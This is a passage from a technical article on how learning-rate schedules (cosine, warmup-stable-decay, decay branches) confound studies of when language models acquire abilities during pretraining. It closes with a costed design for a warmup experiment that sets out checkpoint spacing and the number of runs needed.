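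The original run was about 19 times as long, so at step 100,000 its learning rate was still close to the peak. Comparing the modified model with that checkpoint would have mixed the effects of the experiments and the decay. Bordt and Pawelczyk instead took the original checkpoint at step 90,000 and gave it the same 10,000-step decay on unmodified data. The two finished models were almost equal, with validation losses of 2.610 for the modified model and 2.609 for the original. They answered 55.2% and 55.5% of held-out benchmark questions correctly.

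The same baseline also came surprisingly close to the full OLMo-2-1B run, averaging 43.0 over 16 benchmarks against the full run's 45.8, even though the full run trained on 4 trillion tokens and the baseline on 210 billion. The full run was scored at the end of its main stage. If its learning rate had not yet fallen to zero there, the schedule partly explains the small gap.

This control takes much more compute than averaging. The 100,000-step run took 15 days on eight H100 graphics cards, so a 10,000-step branch would take about a day and a half. Branches from ten checkpoints would take as much compute as the whole run.

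Branching also complicates dating when a model learned something, because each branch trains on more text before it is tested. A model that branches off at step 20,000 and decays its learning rate for 10,000 steps has trained on 30,000 steps of text when the researcher tests it. In a cosine run, the branches also start at different learning rates. In Pythia, a branch from step 20,000 would start at 96% of the peak rate and one from step 117,000 at 17%, so the early branch would move the weights much further.

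Decay also affects probe results. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* reports that linear probes on a model's hidden layers got steadily better at predicting text during the decay, and that the final layers had the largest relative improvement. A probe can therefore pass a threshold earlier on decayed branches than on the checkpoints they started from, especially in late layers.

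All branches should use the same decay curve and the same number of decay steps. The exact curve seems to matter little. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* compares versions of the one-minus-square-root curve that use different exponents and finds only marginal differences, except for curves that spend most of the decay at a very low rate. The length matters more, because if each branch decayed for a tenth of the training so far, later checkpoints would get longer decays, and some of their apparent progress would come from the extra decay steps.

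### Use the constant stretch of a WSD run

Branches are easier to compare when they all start from the same learning rate, as they do in a warmup-stable-decay run. Liu and colleagues chose this schedule for LLM-jp-4 partly because they wanted to compare checkpoints from several points in training. Under this schedule, finished models at different token counts share the same warmup and constant-rate phase.

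They also tested whether the schedule would make the model worse. In a 100,000-step experiment with a proxy model, a WSD run with a 20,000-step decay ended with a lower loss than a cosine run. At 500,000 steps, or about 2 trillion tokens, WSD runs with long decays beat the cosine run on loss and on combined Japanese and English tests. Longer decays gave better results within the range they tried, and the length of the decay mattered far more than whether it ended at zero or at the cosine's minimum. Developers therefore don't seem to lose performance by using a schedule that is also better for developmental research.

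The constant stretch removes most of the schedule's influence on comparisons over time. The main exception is the weight norms, which take a while to settle after warmup. By Kosson and colleagues' formula, the gap between the norms and their final value shrinks to about 5% within 50,000 steps at the 8B model's peak rate. That leaves more than 2.8 million steps of phase 1 in which the schedule shouldn't make the norms drift.

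However, these checkpoints are noisy and unannealed. Liu and colleagues saw test scores rise quickly on each of the 8B model's decay branches once the learning rate began to fall. At the end of phase 2, the jump was especially large on GSM8K and on a set of hard reasoning questions that the model answers step by step. A researcher who looked only at the constant-rate stretch might conclude that the model couldn't yet solve such problems, although a short decay would have revealed the ability.

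The phase 1 branches end at only three points, too few to date precisely when a model learns something. Averaging checkpoints could provide estimates at other points, because while the learning rate is constant, the same averaging method approximates the same decay throughout. Comparing the averaged models with the three branches would show how well averaging predicts the scores of models whose learning rate was actually decayed.

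Training at a constant learning rate still doesn't show how the value of that rate affects when a property appears. All the checkpoints of a run share one peak rate, and the property might have appeared sooner with a higher one.

### Retrain with a different schedule

Only new training runs can show what a different warmup or peak learning rate would have done. The researcher keeps the starting weights, data order and batch size the same and changes one part of the schedule. He et al. did this for the warmup with one of their 31M models. Pythia's two versions already provide such a comparison for the minimum learning rate.

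Full training runs take a lot of computing time, but studying a change early in training doesn't require a full run. The table gives the time Biderman and colleagues needed for full runs on A100 graphics cards, as Sanyal and colleagues list it, and the share of that time for the first 2,048 steps.

| Model | Full run, GPU hours | First 2,048 steps, GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 4,830 | 69 |
| 2.8B | 14,240 | 204 |
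| 6.9B | 33,500 | 480 |
| 12B | 72,300 | 1,035 |

Testing the warmup is therefore practical even at the model sizes used in many published findings. Testing the floor takes longer because its effect appears at the end of training. A change to the peak rate is the hardest to interpret because it alters the speed of learning, the scatter and the stability of training together. If a model then learned something earlier or later, the study couldn't tell which of the three was responsible.

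Researchers should also check that a new run followed the intended schedule. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that retrained Pythia-160M runs ended up with different schedules because two versions of GPT-NeoX implement them differently. The cumulative learning rate was about 6% higher with one version. A scaled cosine accumulates about 7% more than one that the library cuts off at the floor, which may be how the two versions differ.

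### How many checkpoints does a warmup test need?

A researcher could test whether the warmup determines when an early change happens in a model like Pythia-1B by doubling the warmup from 1,430 to 2,860 steps. On the cumulative clock, this multiplies the step at which the change happens by $\sqrt2$ if the change originally happens during warmup. The latest such change moves from step 1,430 to step 2,022, so a run of 2,048 steps is long enough. Halving the warmup would be a weaker test, because only changes that originally happen before about step 1,011 would move earlier by the full factor of $\sqrt2$.

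The table compares three ways of spacing checkpoints from step 64 to step 2,048, a range of five doublings. The last column gives the true factors by which the two dates could differ and still produce the same observation.

| Each step number is the last one times | Checkpoints | Observed shift if the true factor is $\sqrt2$ | Factors that fit this observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | none or one checkpoint | 0.5 to 2 if none, 1 to 4 if one |
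| $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ | 11 | one checkpoint | 1 to 2 |
| $\sqrt[4]2 \approx 1.19$ | 21 | two checkpoints | 1.19 to 1.68 |

Eleven checkpoints look sufficient, since the shift always shows up. But two runs whose dates differ by only 1% can also land on neighbouring checkpoints if one happens just before a save and the other just after it. With 21 checkpoints, a shift of two can't come from equal dates. The researcher would save at step

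$$t_n = 64 \cdot 2^{n/4}, \qquad n = 0, 1, \dots, 20$$

rounded to whole numbers, which gives 64, 76, 91, 108, 128 and so on up to 2,048. Pythia has six public checkpoints over nearly the same range.

Chance differences between runs also limit what the study can detect. With three runs for each warmup, a shift by a factor of $\sqrt2$ is just large enough to be significant at the 5% level if the measured dates have a standard deviation of about 15%. With 21 checkpoints, the checkpoint spacing contributes about 5%, so the seeds can contribute about 14%, because the variances of independent errors add. With six checkpoints, the spacing alone contributes 20%, which already exceeds the 15% limit. To detect the shift reliably and not just half the time, the researcher would need a smaller spread or more runs.

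For a 1B model, the six runs would take about 415 GPU hours and produce 126 checkpoints, or roughly 250 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. If the longer warmup delays the change by a factor of about $\sqrt2$, that supports the cumulative clock. If the timing doesn't change, the number of steps or the amount of text is the better guide, and the researcher would have to vary the batch size to tell those two apart.
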